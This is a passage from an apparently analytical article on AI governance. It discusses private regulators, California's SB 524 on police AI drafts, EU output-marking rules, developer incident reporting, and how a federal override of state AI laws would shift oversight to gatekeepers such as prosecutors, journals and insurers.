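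A public office that finds 36 evaluators too few to inspect models directly might manage to oversee a handful of private regulators, but it would still need enough expertise to notice when one of them was wrong. If the few firms able to do this work all depended on two or three big developers for their income, revoking a licence would be difficult. Critics of industry influence will also notice that Clark's company would be one of the regulators' customers.

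### Where the two approaches meet

Some statutes produce the records that gatekeepers lack. California's SB 524 requires police to keep AI drafts, which prosecutors and defence lawyers can ask to see. The EU's transparency rules apply earlier, when the output is generated. Since August 2026, companies that offer new systems for generating text, images, sound or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Companies with systems already on the market had until December 2. More than 180 organisations signed a code of practice on how to do this, according to 高.

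Journals and courts could use such marks, though at first mostly for images and audio. In August, OpenAI described how it marks both and said that text might follow as standards matured. As with earlier watermarks, a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote something.

Developers' confidential reports are less useful. An insurer deciding whether to cover a firm that relies on a model would benefit from knowing about the developer's near misses, but it can't see what the developer reports to California. Publishing every detail could help attackers. A summary that named the model and the type of failure would carry much less risk and let insurers and public buyers ask better questions.

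Refusals also influence regulation. Campaigners quoted King County's memo when they argued for stricter rules on police reports. A refusal can also reduce the pressure to legislate. In Connecticut, the prosecutors' moratorium made the public defenders' bill moot. Insurers have begun to make legal compliance a condition of cover, and the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules delays some of the obligations they could require clients to meet.

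If the federal override covered only AI development, as the June draft does, it would suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would not affect prosecutors' memos, journal policies or insurance exclusions, because they are not state laws about development. More of the governance of AI would then be left to gatekeepers, who could do nothing about an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

A broader override of "state AI laws" could reach further, depending on how it defined them. SB 524 would be an obvious target because it applies only when AI has helped write a police report, although courts might doubt that Congress can dictate how a state's own police write reports. Florida's citation rule would be safer. It requires lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist, however they found them, so it would be hard to describe as a law about AI.
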